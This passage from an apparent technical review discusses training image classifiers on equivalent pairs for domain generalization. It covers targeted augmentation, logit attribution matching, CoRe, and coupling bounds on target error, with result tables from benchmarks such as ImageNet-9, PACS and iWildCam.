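In Camelyon's tissue images, the main visible difference between hospitals is stain colour. Gao and colleagues vary the colour along the axes of the two stains, haematoxylin and eosin, which changes the average stain level but not the tissue structure. If stain depth helped to identify tumours, training on these pairs would teach the network to ignore it too.

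NICO has no empty frames, so Gao and colleagues made some by painting the object in each photograph black, then pasted other objects on top. A plane may partly cover the black silhouette of a cow, for example. They cut out the objects in 20 images per class, which took about three seconds per image, so targeted pairs can take little work to make.

### Generated and matched images

For PACS, Gao and colleagues used Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. They converted a photograph into the model's internal representation, added a little noise, and ran the model to remove the noise, guided by a prompt for a minimalist outline drawing of the photograph's class, such as a horse. This should change the style and keep the object. The result would still look like a photograph if they added too little noise, and might show a different horse if they added too much. That drawing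 could still have the right label, because the prompt names the class. The translation networks of Robey and colleagues learn the change of style from the source domains instead of a prompt, but they can also alter the object.

Sketches are one of the PACS test domains, so these pairs imitate a style that the classifier is later tested on. The training set contained no pictures from the held-out domain, but whoever wrote the prompt knew roughly what one test domain would look like.

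With several source domains, one can also look for pairs among the existing data. For each class, MatchDG, the algorithm in *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching*, takes the domain with the most examples as a base and pairs each example there with a random example of the same class from every other domain. It then trains a representation in which paired examples lie close together, and replaces the random partners with the nearest neighbours of the same class in that representation. A second phase trains the classifier on the new pairs.

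MatchDG pairs examples of the same class from different domains, but whether they share anything else depends on the representation used to find nearest neighbours. If the representation groups pictures by pose, a gull facing left may be paired with a grebe facing left. Matching their features does not reduce the network's reliance on pose, and it removes information about the bird. Several examples can also have the same nearest neighbour, so some pictures may appear in many pairs and others in none. MatchDG also needs class labels, and its pairs contain only the variation between the source domains.

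### Paraphrases

A text can be reworded without changing its meaning, but a small edit can also reverse the meaning, and automatic measures of similarity may miss the reversal. Mohr, Dujany and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders*, tested an encoder that turns texts into lists of numbers, which should be similar when the texts have similar meanings. They measured how well its similarity scores separated correct definitions from negated ones. The encoder scored 0.470, where guessing gives 0.5, so it tended to rate the negated definitions as more similar. Using it to select paraphrases would have let many negations through.

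Mohr and colleagues then trained the encoder on 3.3 million pairs from WordNet and Wiktionary, each made up of two synonyms or a term and its definition. Even dictionary pairs may not be equivalent in context. For example, "fast" and "quick" are synonyms, but "quick" cannot replace "fast" in "fast asleep". The table gives the proportion of noun phrases for which the encoder ranked the right paraphrase first among 4,000 candidates.

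| Kind of phrase | Example | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersective | red car | 0.332 | 0.403 |
| Subsective | large ant | 0.229 | 0.279 |
| Relational | electric car | 0.356 | 0.194 |
| Modal | alleged thief | 0.194 | 0.196 |
| Privative | toy gun | 0.065 | 0.070 |
| All | | 0.235 | 0.234 |

The average score hardly changed, but the score on relational phrases fell by almost half. In a relational phrase, the modifier implies an unstated relation, such as electricity powering a car. Mohr and colleagues argue that synonyms and definitions contain too little information about such relations. The training also used altered definitions as negative examples, so the positive pairs may not fully explain the drop. A version without the negatives, which also combined the encoder's layers differently, scored 0.271.

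That version, trained without negatives, scored only 0.528 on the negation test, while the same design with negatives scored 0.984. So the encoder learned from equivalent pairs which differences to ignore, but very little about which ones matter. In classification, that information has to come from the labels. These experiments tested retrieval, so they are only indirect evidence about classifiers, and each version was trained only once.

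Whether a paraphrase is equivalent also depends on the task. Half of the 4,000 test pairs are looser paraphrases, some of which use a broader noun. Replacing "red car" with "red vehicle" doesn't matter when classifying descriptions by colour, but it does when separating cars from lorries.

### Pairs that match for one class only

Copy-and-paste causes the same problem in pictures, as with the deer that loses the small bird behind it. Suppose one feature of the network measures the presence of deer and another the presence of birds. Both are 1 in the original, but the bird feature drops to 0 in the copy. Feature matching then gives a penalty of 1, which training can lower by making the network less sensitive to birds. Matching the probabilities or logits of all classes has a similar effect if the "bird" output uses the bird feature.

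Logit attribution matching (LAM), the class-specific penalty of Gao and colleagues, avoids most of this. Write $f_u(x)$ for the value of feature $u$ and $w_{uy}$ for its weight in the logit of class $y$. Leaving out a constant, the logit is a sum of contributions, one per feature:

$$z_y(x)=\sum_u f_u(x)\,w_{uy}.$$

For a pair that preserves class $y$, an obvious first step is to match only that class's logit, with the penalty $(z_y(x)-z_y(\tilde x))^2$. The "bird" logit can then change freely when the bird disappears. But one feature can still offset another, as brightness offset water in the gull example. LAM therefore matches each contribution separately:

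$$r^{\mathrm{LAM}}=\sum_u\left(f_u(x)\,w_{uy}-f_u(\tilde x)\,w_{uy}\right)^2=\sum_u w_{uy}^2\left(f_u(x)-f_u(\tilde x)\right)^2.$$

In the gull example, logit matching reached a penalty of zero with "waterbird" weights of 0.25 on water and −0.25 on brightness. With these weights, the contribution of water changes from 0.25 to −0.25 between the two pictures, and that of brightness from −0.75 to −0.25. Under LAM, each change adds 0.25 to the penalty, for a total of 0.5. If the features are held fixed, the LAM penalty is zero only when both weights are zero, so one pair is enough to remove a shortcut that took two pairs to remove with logit matching. Halving every feature and doubling every weight lowers the feature-matching penalty but not the LAM penalty, because the contributions stay the same.

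For a network with $m$ features, the squared difference between the two logits for the named class is at most $m\,r^{\mathrm{LAM}}$. A small LAM penalty therefore implies similar logits, but the converse does not hold.

The right-hand form of the equation shows that training can reduce the penalty either by moving weight to features that agree across the pair or by making the heavily weighted features agree. On ImageNet-9, Gao and colleagues found that LAM left far fewer large weights in the last layer than the other two methods they examined.

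They also state that LAM does not affect the other classes, which is not quite true, because all classes share the same features. If the bird feature has a weight of zero in the "deer" logit, removing the bird adds nothing to the penalty. But if the weight is −0.5, removing it adds 0.25, and training can reduce that either by moving the weight towards zero or by making the network less sensitive to birds.

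### The test with a second animal

iWildCam-N, the version of iWildCam with an extra animal in the background, tests how much this matters. Gao and colleagues kept the added animal smaller than the original one and made sure that the two didn't overlap. The table adds the RandAugment results and the other class-specific penalties to the macro F1 scores given earlier:

| Training method | RandAugment | Copy-and-paste |
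|---|---|---|
| Added data | 27.6 | 28.2 |
| KL, all classes | 27.3 | 26.3 |
| JS, all classes | 26.6 | 25.5 |
| Logits, all classes | 26.5 | 23.9 |
| Features | 26.2 | 25.3 |
| Probability of the named class | 28.0 | 28.3 |
| Logit of the named class | 27.9 | 28.8 |
| LAM | 28.4 | 29.8 |

Comparing the two columns supports the explanation. The four all-class penalties score 0.3 to 1.4 points below added data with RandAugment, which usually keeps the second animal in the picture, and 1.9 to 4.3 points below with copy-and-paste, which removes it. Restricting logit matching to the named class raises its score from 23.9 to 28.8, and matching separate contributions adds one more point, so the restriction accounts for most of the recovery.

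Even LAM gains less on iWildCam-N than on the original photographs (1.6 points over added data, compared with 4.7). The shared features may be one reason. Every picture in iWildCam-N contains a second species, so the experiment shows that the failure can occur but doesn't measure how often it would occur in ordinary data.

LAM requires knowing which class each pair preserves. Gao and colleagues made their pairs from labelled training images, so they needed no extra labels. But LAM can't use a large collection of unlabelled photographs, as the all-class penalties can. Each pair also constrains only one class. A pair showing a gull on two backgrounds discourages the network from using water as evidence for "waterbird", but pairs of landbirds are needed to directly discourage it from using land as evidence for "landbird".

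If a pair matches for every class, LAM ignores useful information. On Camelyon with stain changes, LAM scored 93.5%, slightly below JS and feature matching. The gaps are smaller than the standard deviation across LAM's three runs, so they are weak evidence.

### Generic and targeted pairs compared

Gao and colleagues ran added data and LAM with both kinds of augmentation on their five benchmarks, scored as before.

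| Benchmark | RandAugment, added data | RandAugment, LAM | Targeted, added data | Targeted, LAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | 85.3 | 85.6 | 86.0 | 88.1 |
| NICO | 96.0 | 96.1 | 95.9 | 96.5 |
| PACS | 83.3 | 83.8 | 84.5 | 86.0 |
| iWildCam | 33.8 | 36.4 | 36.5 | 41.2 |
| Camelyon | 84.3 | 89.0 | 90.5 | 93.5 |
| Average | 76.6 | 78.2 | 78.7 | 81.1 |

Targeted augmentation improves the average by 2.1 points when the augmented images are added as ordinary data and by 2.9 points with LAM. It augmented only about 5% of the training images on ImageNet-9 and NICO and 10% on PACS, while RandAugment augmented all of them. On iWildCam, LAM with generic pairs does as well as adding targeted images as ordinary data, so using pairs better can partly make up for having worse pairs.

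But the comparison favours the targeted augmentation, because its designers knew what would change in the target domain. For example, the ImageNet-9 pairs replace the background with black, and the test replaces it with a random one. If the shift had been in the camera lens instead, the targeted pairs would have lost much of their advantage.

The quality of the cut-out also matters. Gao and colleagues tested this on ImageNet-9 by extracting the foreground in three ways: with the dataset's rectangular bounding boxes, with a segmentation network called FCN, and with GrabCut, an older method that separates an object from its surroundings.

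| Cut-out | Added data | LAM |
|---|---|---|
| Bounding box | 85.2 | 85.9 |
| FCN | 83.9 | 86.6 |
| GrabCut | 86.0 | 88.1 |

GrabCut is best in both columns, but the order of the other two methods is reversed. A box usually contains the whole object along with some background, so it is a reasonable training example. It is less useful as half of a pair, because the background inside the box is the same in both pictures and the penalty cannot reduce the network's reliance on it. FCN removes more of the background but may also remove part of the object. This would explain the order, though Gao and colleagues don't report the variation between runs for this test, and boxes and FCN differ by only 0.7 points with LAM.

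### Transformations that change the label

Some augmentations change the true output. Yang and colleagues call an augmentation misspecified if the copy and the original have different expected outputs, and they extend their analysis of linear regression to this case. As before, there are $N$ inputs with $d$ coordinates and noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and the augmentation moves the inputs in $d_{\mathrm{aug}}$ directions. Some of those directions now affect the true output, and $C^2$ is the average squared change that the augmentation causes in it.

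Training minimises the squared error on the original labels plus $\lambda$ times the average squared difference between the outputs for originals and copies. With a suitable $\lambda$, the expected error beyond that of the true function is at most

$$\frac{(d-d_{\mathrm{aug}})\,\sigma^2}{N}+C\sigma\sqrt{\frac{T}{N}},$$

where $T$ compares the spread of the inputs with the size of the augmentation's changes. The first term is the error that the penalty achieves with exactly equivalent pairs. The second is the cost of misspecification, which is zero if $C=0$ and shrinks as $N$ grows. When the copies go into the training set with the original labels, the expected error is at least

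$$\frac{d\,\sigma^2}{cN}+B^2,$$

where $c$ depends on how the augmentation distorts the inputs. The bias $B^2$ arises because the copies have wrong labels, and more data of the same kind does not reduce it.

A single direction is enough to show why a finite $\lambda$ helps. Let $v^2$ be the error from ignoring that direction completely, and let $t$ be $\lambda$ times the relative size of the augmentation's changes along it. From the proof by Yang and colleagues, the direction contributes an expected error of

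$$\frac{1}{(1+t)^2}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{N}+\frac{t^2}{(1+t)^2}\cdot v^2.$$

The penalty reduces the error from noise (the first term) but adds error by suppressing real signal (the second term). With $\sigma=1$, $N=50$ and $v^2=0.01$, the error is 0.02 without a penalty, all from noise, and 0.01 if training forces exact equality, all from lost signal. The best choice is $t=\sigma^2/(Nv^2)=2$, which gives an error of about 0.007. If the direction is irrelevant, $v=0$ and the best penalty is infinitely strong.

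Yang and colleagues also simulated a regression with 30 coordinates, ten of which matter. They made the copies by adding noise to 24 coordinates, including four of the ten that matter. The best weight was 3.2.

The best $\lambda$ shrinks as $N$ grows, so with enough labelled data the penalised method avoids the damage from bad pairs by hardly using the pairs at all. This helps accuracy on the original inputs, which is what the theorem measures. On a new domain it can also hurt, because a smaller $\lambda$ weakens the pressure on the classifier to ignore differences between inputs that really are equivalent.

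Yang and colleagues tested stronger augmentation on CIFAR-100 by applying up to ten random transformations in a row. Each extra crop or flip moves the image further from the original and makes its label less likely to fit.

| Transformations in a row | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added data (%) | 68.56 | 69.32 | 69.97 | 69.66 |
| Penalty, $\lambda=10$ (%) | 70.66 | 70.65 | 70.01 | 68.95 |

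Accuracy with the penalty falls from 70.66% to 68.95%, while accuracy with added data improves up to five transformations and ends 0.7 points above that of the penalty. Yang and colleagues think that the penalty enforced agreement between images whose labels no longer matched. This result does not necessarily contradict their theorem, which favours the penalty when the augmentation is misspecified, because the theorem assumes a suitable $\lambda$ for each augmentation and the experiment kept $\lambda$ at 10 throughout. A smaller $\lambda$ might have restored the penalty's lead at ten transformations.

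### Strong alignment within a class

In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026) varied the strength of a related penalty over a much wider range on PACS. They penalised differences between the features of the same class in different source domains, and measured accuracy on the target domain and how well a second classifier could identify the source domain from the features.

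| Penalty weight | Source domain identified (%) | Target accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.42 | 89.24 |
| 0.001 | 92.51 | 89.24 |
| 0.01 | 89.51 | 91.69 |
| 0.1 | 80.09 | 89.24 |
| 1 | 75.51 | 84.11 |
| 10 | 34.62 | 16.14 |

Target accuracy is highest at a weight of 0.01, where the source domain can still be predicted from the features about nine times in ten. At a weight of 10, the features contain almost no information about the domain, with predictions close to the one in three expected from guessing. But they also contain almost no information about the class, and accuracy falls close to the one in seven expected from guessing. This drop is far too large to be noise. The peak is less certain because it rests on a single weight and one split of the data, and it is odd that three different weights give exactly 89.24%.

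This penalty aligns domains within a class, not equivalent pairs. It pushes the group of sketched horses towards the group of photographed horses, although the two groups contain different horses in different poses, so it may remove some content. In a separate comparison, Nguyen and colleagues aligned every class across every pair of source domains and reached 87.1% on PACS, against 89.1% for the same architecture with no alignment. Equivalent pairs should allow a stronger penalty, because their members differ only in style. They are still not safe at every weight, since constant features satisfy both kinds of penalty perfectly. The sweep does not show how much of the harm comes from matching different horses and how much from a weight that overwhelms the labelled loss.

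## When agreement on pairs carries accuracy to a new domain

Gao and colleagues justify training on equivalent pairs with a theorem about an ideal classifier, one that is invariant over all equivalent pairs and not only the sampled ones. The theorem uses their model of content and style and has four conditions:

1. Different contents almost always generate different inputs, so an input determines its content.
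2. Every content that occurs in the target domain also occurs in the source domain. In symbols, $\operatorname{supp}P^t(X^c)\subseteq\operatorname{supp}P^s(X^c)$, where the support of a distribution is the set of values with positive probability.
3. The classifier has the lowest possible cross-entropy loss in the source domain.
4. The classifier gives the same class probabilities to both members of every equivalent pair.

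The conclusion is that the classifier also has the lowest possible cross-entropy loss in the target domain.

### The proof, and what each condition excludes

By condition 4, the output depends only on content. Write $q(y\mid c)$ for the probability that the classifier gives to class $y$ on any input with content $c$. The source loss is then an average over contents, and style drops out:

$$L_s=\sum_c P^s(c)\,\ell(c),\qquad \ell(c)=-\sum_y P^*(y\mid c)\log q(y\mid c).$$

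The term $\ell(c)$ is smallest when $q(y\mid c)$ equals the true label probability $P^*(y\mid c)$. Condition 1 allows $q$ to vary independently for each content, so the source loss is minimal only if $\ell(c)$ is minimal for every content that occurs in the source. The target loss, $\sum_c P^t(c)\,\ell(c)$, has the same terms with different weights. By condition 2, every content that occurs in the target also occurs in the source, so its $\ell(c)$ is already minimal, and the target loss is therefore minimal too.

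This argument assumes that the classifier can fit each content without losing accuracy on another. A small network may have to misclassify some rare birds to get the common ones right. Even if it has the lowest source loss of any network its size, it can do badly in a domain where the birds that were rare in the source are common.

For each condition, there is a classifier that satisfies the other three and still fails. Without condition 4, that classifier could be the background rule, if the source has no exceptions to it. But if the source contained every bird on every background, however rarely, the classifier with the lowest loss would have to classify the rare combinations correctly too, and conditions 1 to 3 would be enough. In theory, invariance matters for combinations of content and style that the source never produces. In practice, rare combinations can be almost as bad as missing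 ones, as they were for the 2019 Waterbirds network.

Without condition 3, the classifier could label everything "landbird". Without condition 2, the source might contain no puffins, and a classifier could then label every puffin "landbird" on every background without increasing its source loss.

Condition 1 is less intuitive. Suppose all the pictures are silhouettes, gulls and crows have identical silhouettes, and 90% of the source birds are gulls. The classifier minimizes its loss by giving "waterbird" a probability of 90% for every silhouette, which also makes it perfectly invariant. If only 10% of the target birds are gulls, the classifier still predicts "waterbird" every time and is wrong on 90% of them.

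### An approximate version

No trained network meets conditions 3 and 4 exactly. Gao and colleagues note that the condition on support can be relaxed when approximately optimal performance is enough, but they don't derive a bound. A simple bound on the error rate follows from matching each target input to a source input.

Suppose there is a way to draw a source input $X$, a target input $X'$ and a label $Y$ together, so that $(X,Y)$ follows the source distribution, $(X',Y)$ follows the target distribution, and $X$ and $X'$ are equivalent. Such a joint draw is called a coupling. The pairs $(X,X')$ are the deployment pairs, with distribution $Q$. If the classifier is wrong about $X'$, then either it is also wrong about $X$ or it gives the two inputs different answers. Therefore

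$$\Pr[f(X')\neq Y]\ \le\ \Pr[f(X)\neq Y]+d_Q(f).$$

For example, a classifier with a source error of 3% and a disagreement rate of 4% on deployment pairs has a target error of at most 7%, which it reaches if every disagreement turns a right answer into a wrong one. With two classes, a disagreement on an input that the classifier got wrong in the source must correct the mistake. The target error could therefore be as low as 1%, if the disagreements correct all the source errors and the remaining 1% of pairs add new ones.

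Many couplings may link the same two domains, and the bound holds for each. In Waterbirds, bird and background match in 95% of source images and 50% of target images. Suppose each kind of bird is equally common in both domains. Pairing each bird's source and target backgrounds at random changes the background in half of the pairs. The background rule has a source error of 5% and would label the two images differently in 50% of these pairs, so the bound is 55%. A better coupling keeps the background the same wherever possible, so it changes in only 45% of pairs. This lowers the bound to 50%, which equals the rule's error in the target domain.

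### When content frequencies change

The coupling above requires each content to be equally common in both domains. If some are more common in the target, the source error can understate how much they matter. Suppose that no content is more than $B$ times as common in the target as in the source. Imagine an intermediate domain with the target's content frequencies and the source's style for each content. Errors on any one content count at most $B$ times as much there as in the source, so the error in the intermediate domain is at most $B$ times the source error. Coupling this domain to the target then gives

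$$\text{target error}\ \le\ B\times\text{source error}+d_Q(f).$$

With $B=2$, a source error of 3% and a disagreement rate of 4%, the target error is at most $2\times 3\%+4\%=10\%$. This requires measuring the disagreement rate on pairs with the target's content frequencies. If the pairs had the source's frequencies, the disagreement rate could also double in the target, and the bound would be $6\%+8\%=14\%$. Contents that are rarer in the target than in the source don't raise the bound.

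In the silhouette example, crows go from 10% of the birds to 90%, so $B=9$. The source error is 10% and the disagreement rate is zero, so the bound is 90%, which equals the actual error. Unrecoverable content needs no separate condition here, because the mistakes it causes are already part of the source error.

The derivation assumes that both members of a deployment pair have the same label, that content frequencies change by at most a factor of $B$, and that the two rates on the right are true rates over whole distributions, not sample estimates. It makes no assumption about the network, the loss or the training method.

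### Large and small shifts in style

The coupling bound applies to one target domain at a time. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen instead prove two theorems about the worst domain in a range. Both theorems are for CoRe, their penalty on the variance within groups of inputs that share content.

The first theorem allows shifts of any size. It concerns logistic regression with two classes, which scores an image $x$ by $\theta^\top x$, and it assumes that style affects the image linearly:

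$$x=k(x^{\text{core}})+W x^{\text{style}}.$$

Here $x^{\text{core}}$ is the content, $x^{\text{style}}$ consists of $q$ style variables, and the matrix $W$ converts them into changes in pixels. Shifting the style by $\Delta$ changes the score by $\theta^\top W\Delta$. Unless $\theta^\top W$ is exactly zero, a large enough shift makes the classifier confidently wrong, and because logistic loss has no upper limit, the worst-case loss is infinite. Ordinary training makes $\theta^\top W$ nonzero with probability 1, because in a finite sample some style variable is almost certain to correlate slightly with the class by chance, and using it lowers the training loss.

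With an infinitely strong penalty, CoRe forces the scores within each group to be equal. Two pictures in a group differ only by $W$ times the difference in their styles, so each pair stops the classifier from using one direction of style. Once pairs have ruled out $q$ independent directions, $\theta^\top W=0$ and style has no effect on the score. The theorem therefore requires at least as many grouped examples as style dimensions, where a pair counts as one and a group of $k$ pictures as $k-1$. When this requirement is met, CoRe's worst-case loss approaches the lowest that any such classifier can achieve as the training set grows. In the gull example, logit matching likewise needed two pairs to remove the network's use of water and brightness.

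The count is encouragingly small, but it relies heavily on linearity, which Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen call an important assumption. Replacing a lake with a forest, for example, does not add a fixed pattern to a photograph. Even in the linear case, a thousand pairs whose images differ only in brightness would supply only one direction. The infinite loss of ordinary training may also overstate the problem in practice, because the loss is infinite whether the classifier relies on style a lot or hardly at all, while real shifts are limited (pixel brightness, for example, has a maximum).

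The second theorem concerns small shifts. Let $\xi$ be the largest average squared size of the shift, in units of the standard deviation of style within a group. To first order, the worst-case loss is

$$\text{source loss}+\sqrt{\xi}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{sd}(\text{loss}\mid Y,\mathrm{ID})\right],$$

where $\mathrm{ID}$ identifies the person or object, and the second factor is the average standard deviation of the loss within a group. If $\xi=0.04$, the shift is a fifth of a standard deviation. A classifier with a source loss of 0.10 and an average within-group standard deviation of 0.15 would then have a worst-case loss of about $0.10+0.2\times0.15=0.13$.

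The formula works because natural variation within a group shows how sensitive the loss is to style. With one style variable, the standard deviation of the loss is roughly the slope of the loss times the standard deviation of the style. A shift in style of $\sqrt{\xi}$ standard deviations in the harmful direction therefore raises the loss by roughly $\sqrt{\xi}$ times the standard deviation of the loss. Minimising the worst-case loss is then roughly the same as training with a penalty weight of $\lambda=\sqrt{\xi}$.

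This penalty is the standard deviation of the loss, whereas CoRe's classification experiments penalised the variance of the logits. The theorem uses exact population averages and assumes that style varies little within each group. For larger shifts the loss may curve upwards, which would make the straight-line estimate too low. The theorem's error term is also loose. It is of order $\max(\xi,\zeta)$, where $\zeta$ bounds the variance of style within a group, and this is at least as large as the order of the penalty term, $\sqrt{\xi\zeta}$. A direct expansion for a smooth loss suggests an error of order $\sqrt{\xi}\,\zeta$, which is small enough for the formula to be useful when $\zeta$ is small.

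### Known and unknown transformations

If we know the possible changes, we can transform labelled examples directly. In *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization*, Montasser, Shao and Abbe (2024) consider a set $\mathcal T$ of transformations that never change the label, such as rotations. Each transformation $T$ defines a target domain in which every source input $x$ becomes $T(x)$. The deployment pairs $(x,T(x))$ couple the two domains without changing the content frequencies.

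Their learning rule chooses the classifier with the lowest training error on its worst transformation. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the best worst-case error that any classifier in the family $\mathcal H$ achieves, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the number of labelled examples it needs is at most of order

$$\frac{\operatorname{vc}(\mathcal H\circ\mathcal T)+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

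The VC dimension of a family, $\operatorname{vc}$, is the largest number of inputs that its members can label in every possible way. $\mathcal H\circ\mathcal T$ is the family of classifiers that first apply a transformation from $\mathcal T$ and then a classifier from $\mathcal H$. If $\mathcal T$ is finite, $\operatorname{vc}(\mathcal H\circ\mathcal T)$ is at most of order $\operatorname{vc}(\mathcal H)+\log|\mathcal T|$, so the bound grows slowly with the number of transformations. If the transformations are linear and $\mathcal H$ contains every function that starts with a linear map to a fixed number of features, $\operatorname{vc}(\mathcal H\circ\mathcal T)$ is no larger than $\operatorname{vc}(\mathcal H)$, even when there are infinitely many transformations. But Montasser and colleagues construct a family $\mathcal H$ with a VC dimension of 1 for which $\operatorname{vc}(\mathcal H\circ\mathcal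 T)$ is as large as one likes, and every method that returns a member of $\mathcal H$ then needs a number of examples proportional to $\operatorname{vc}(\mathcal H\circ\mathcal T)$.

This result also implies high agreement on the pairs. If a classifier is wrong on at most 3% of the original inputs and at most 3% of the transformed ones, its two predictions can differ on at most 6% of the pairs, because at least one of them is wrong whenever they differ.

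Adding all the transformed copies as labelled data is enough if some classifier in the family is right on every one of them. Otherwise, augmentation minimises the average error over transformations and can leave a high error on one of them. Montasser and colleagues instead retrain repeatedly, giving more weight to transformations with high error, then pick one of the resulting classifiers at random for each prediction. This works for a finite list of transformations, but they argue that it can fail for an infinite one. In their example, a single negative point sits at 5 on the number line, and the transformations add 1, 2, 3 and so on without changing its label. After training on any finite selection of these shifts, a classifier with a single threshold can be right on all of them and switch to "positive" just beyond the largest.

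For cases where nobody knows which transformations matter, they propose a different rule, because aiming for the best worst case can then backfire. In their example, three classifiers have these errors:

| Classifier | $T_1$ | $T_2$ | $T_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 1% | 1% | 49% |
| $h_2$ | 1% | 49% | 49% |
| $h_3$ | 49% | 49% | 49% |

All three have the same worst-case error, so the first rule may return $h_3$. The alternative is to choose the classifier whose training error is at most $\varepsilon$ on as many transformations as possible. Suppose some classifier in the family has an error of at most 1% on $k$ transformations. With enough data and $\varepsilon=3\%$, the chosen classifier then has a true error of at most 9% on at least $k$ transformations. These may not include the transformation that occurs in use. Weights can favour the likelier transformations, but someone has to supply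 them. The only experiment in the paper learns artificial functions of 18 and 21 bits, so the evidence for these rules is almost entirely theoretical.

### When ignoring a feature costs accuracy

An invariant classifier may hold up in a new domain but be less accurate than it could be, since a feature that changes between domains can still carry useful information. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, examine this trade-off for linear regression with plenty of source data and a few labelled target examples. They define invariance as having the same relation between the outcome and a chosen set of features in both domains, and they don't train on pairs.

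Their example has an outcome with two causes and two effects, much as a disease has causes and symptoms. Both causes and one effect shift by an amount $t$ between the domains, while the other effect keeps its relation to the outcome. The first two models below use invariant sets of features, and the third also uses the effect that shifts. The table gives each source-trained model's average squared error in the target domain, calculated from their formulas.

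| Features used | $t=0$ | $t=1$ | $t=2$ | $t=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Causes and the stable effect | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All features | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 1.33 |

Using all the features is best until $t$ reaches about 1.22. Beyond that, the better invariant model performs best, and its advantage grows with the square of the shift. The choice between invariant models also matters, because using only the causes discards a reliable symptom. A consistency penalty can also discard a reliable feature if the pairs vary that feature.

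Source data alone is not enough to determine which model will do best in the target domain. Kostin and colleagues show that labelled target examples can be used to choose, and that the number needed depends on the margin $\Delta$ between the candidates' target errors. With two candidates and unlimited source data, on the order of $1/\Delta$ labelled target examples are enough to match the better candidate, provided that its error is close enough to the best possible and that there are enough examples for the number of features. With far fewer than $1/\Delta$, every algorithm has cases where, with a fixed positive probability, its error exceeds the best possible by at least $\Delta/8$. A large shift therefore makes causal knowledge more valuable and the better candidate easier to identify. In their simulations, four labelled target examples were too few to distinguish between eight candidates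 at medium shifts, but eight examples worked much better.

These results are for squared error in linear models and don't carry over directly to image classifiers, but they agree with the CoRe experiment on image quality, where the penalty helped only when the correlation reversed.

### New content and changed labels

The coupling bound extends to target inputs that have no equivalent in the source. If a fraction $\eta$ of the target inputs has new content, the classifier could be wrong on all of them, which adds $\eta$ to the bound. With 5% new content, the earlier bound of 10% becomes 15%. A species that the source lacks, like the puffin, counts as new content, but a new individual gull need not if similar gulls are common enough in the source.

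A change in the relation between content and label has a similar effect. Suppose that a fraction $\rho$ of the target inputs has familiar content but a different label from the equivalent source input, perhaps because gulls count as landbirds in the new domain. This adds $\rho$ to the bound, and better invariance can't reduce this term. Detecting the change takes labelled target examples rather than unlabelled pairs, because a gull on water and a gull on land are still equivalent under the new definition. If every source-trained candidate does badly on those examples, the procedure of Kostin and colleagues falls back on a model trained only on the target data.

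## How many pairs are needed, and what happens when they are unrepresentative

The bound on target error depends on the disagreement rate on deployment pairs, but training only measures this rate on a finite sample of training pairs. Standard learning theory relates the rate on that sample to the rate on new pairs drawn the same way, but deployment pairs may be drawn differently.

Suppose training picks a classifier from a finite set $H$, and the $m$ training pairs are independent draws from a distribution $P$. A classifier whose disagreement rate exceeds $\varepsilon$ agrees on one random pair with probability below $1-\varepsilon$, and on all $m$ pairs with probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^m\le e^{-\varepsilon m}$. $H$ contains at most $|H|$ such classifiers, so the probability that any of them agrees on every pair is at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and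 solving for $\varepsilon$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier in $H$ that agrees on all the training pairs has

$$d_P(f)\le\frac{\ln|H|+\ln(1/\delta)}{m}.$$

For example, if $H$ has $2^{20}$ members (about a million), $\delta=0.05$ and $m=10{,}000$, the bound is $(13.86+3.00)/10{,}000$, or about 0.17%. The bound holds for all the agreeing classifiers at once, so using labels to choose among them doesn't weaken it.

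A classifier trained with a penalty usually still disagrees on some training pairs. A similar argument bounds its true disagreement rate by its rate on the training pairs plus $\sqrt{(\ln|H|+\ln(1/\delta))/(2m)}$. The added term is 2.9 percentage points in the example, so if the classifier disagrees on 1% of the training pairs, the bound is 3.9%.

Counting classifiers gives useless numbers for neural networks. A network with 25 million parameters of 32 bits each has $\ln|H|\approx5.5\times10^8$, so guaranteeing a disagreement rate of at most 1% would take about 55 billion pairs. Bounds that use the network's structure can require fewer pairs. For two-layer networks, Yang and colleagues need only four augmented copies for each direction in which the augmentation moves the inputs. Testing the trained network on held-out pairs also avoids the problem. The test involves only one classifier, so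 $\ln|H|=0$, and agreement on all of 1,000 held-out pairs bounds the disagreement rate at 0.3% with 95% confidence.

### More variants or more originals

The calculation requires independent pairs. Suppose somebody cuts the birds out of 100 photographs and pastes each onto 100 backgrounds. This makes 10,000 pairs but only 100 different cut-outs. Suppose also that a classifier fails only on white birds, which appear in 3% of photographs. The chance that the 100 photographs include no white bird is $0.97^{100}$, or 4.8%, however many backgrounds are used. With 10,000 separate photographs, the chance would be practically zero. A safe way to apply the bound is to count one pair per photograph, which gives $m=100$ and a bound of 16.9% instead of 0.17%.

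Extra variants of the same original help more when the classifier's failures are spread across originals than when they are concentrated in a few. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the classifier labels an original $x$ and a random variant of it differently. The chance that it agrees on all $k$ variants of a random original is $\mathbb E[(1-p(x))^k]$. If $p(x)=3\%$ for every original, $k$ variants are as informative as $k$ independent pairs. If $p(x)$ is 100% for 3% of originals and zero for the rest, the chance is 97% for every $k$, so variants after the first add no information. The same problem arises when there are many originals but little variety in what is changed, as when 10,000 different birds share two backgrounds.

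Two experiments fit this pattern. On CIFAR-100, Yang and colleagues found that adding more variants of the same 10,000 originals hardly raised accuracy when they trained with the penalty. On ImageNet-9, Gao and colleagues varied the number of originals. They made black-background copies of 5% to 100% of the training images and used the copies either as extra training data or as pairs with LAM, their class-specific penalty.

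| Training images paired | Added data (%) | LAM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86.0 | 88.1 |
| 10% | 86.9 | 88.5 |
| 20% | 86.1 | 88.6 |
| 50% | 87.4 | 89.7 |
| 100% | 87.8 | 90.4 |

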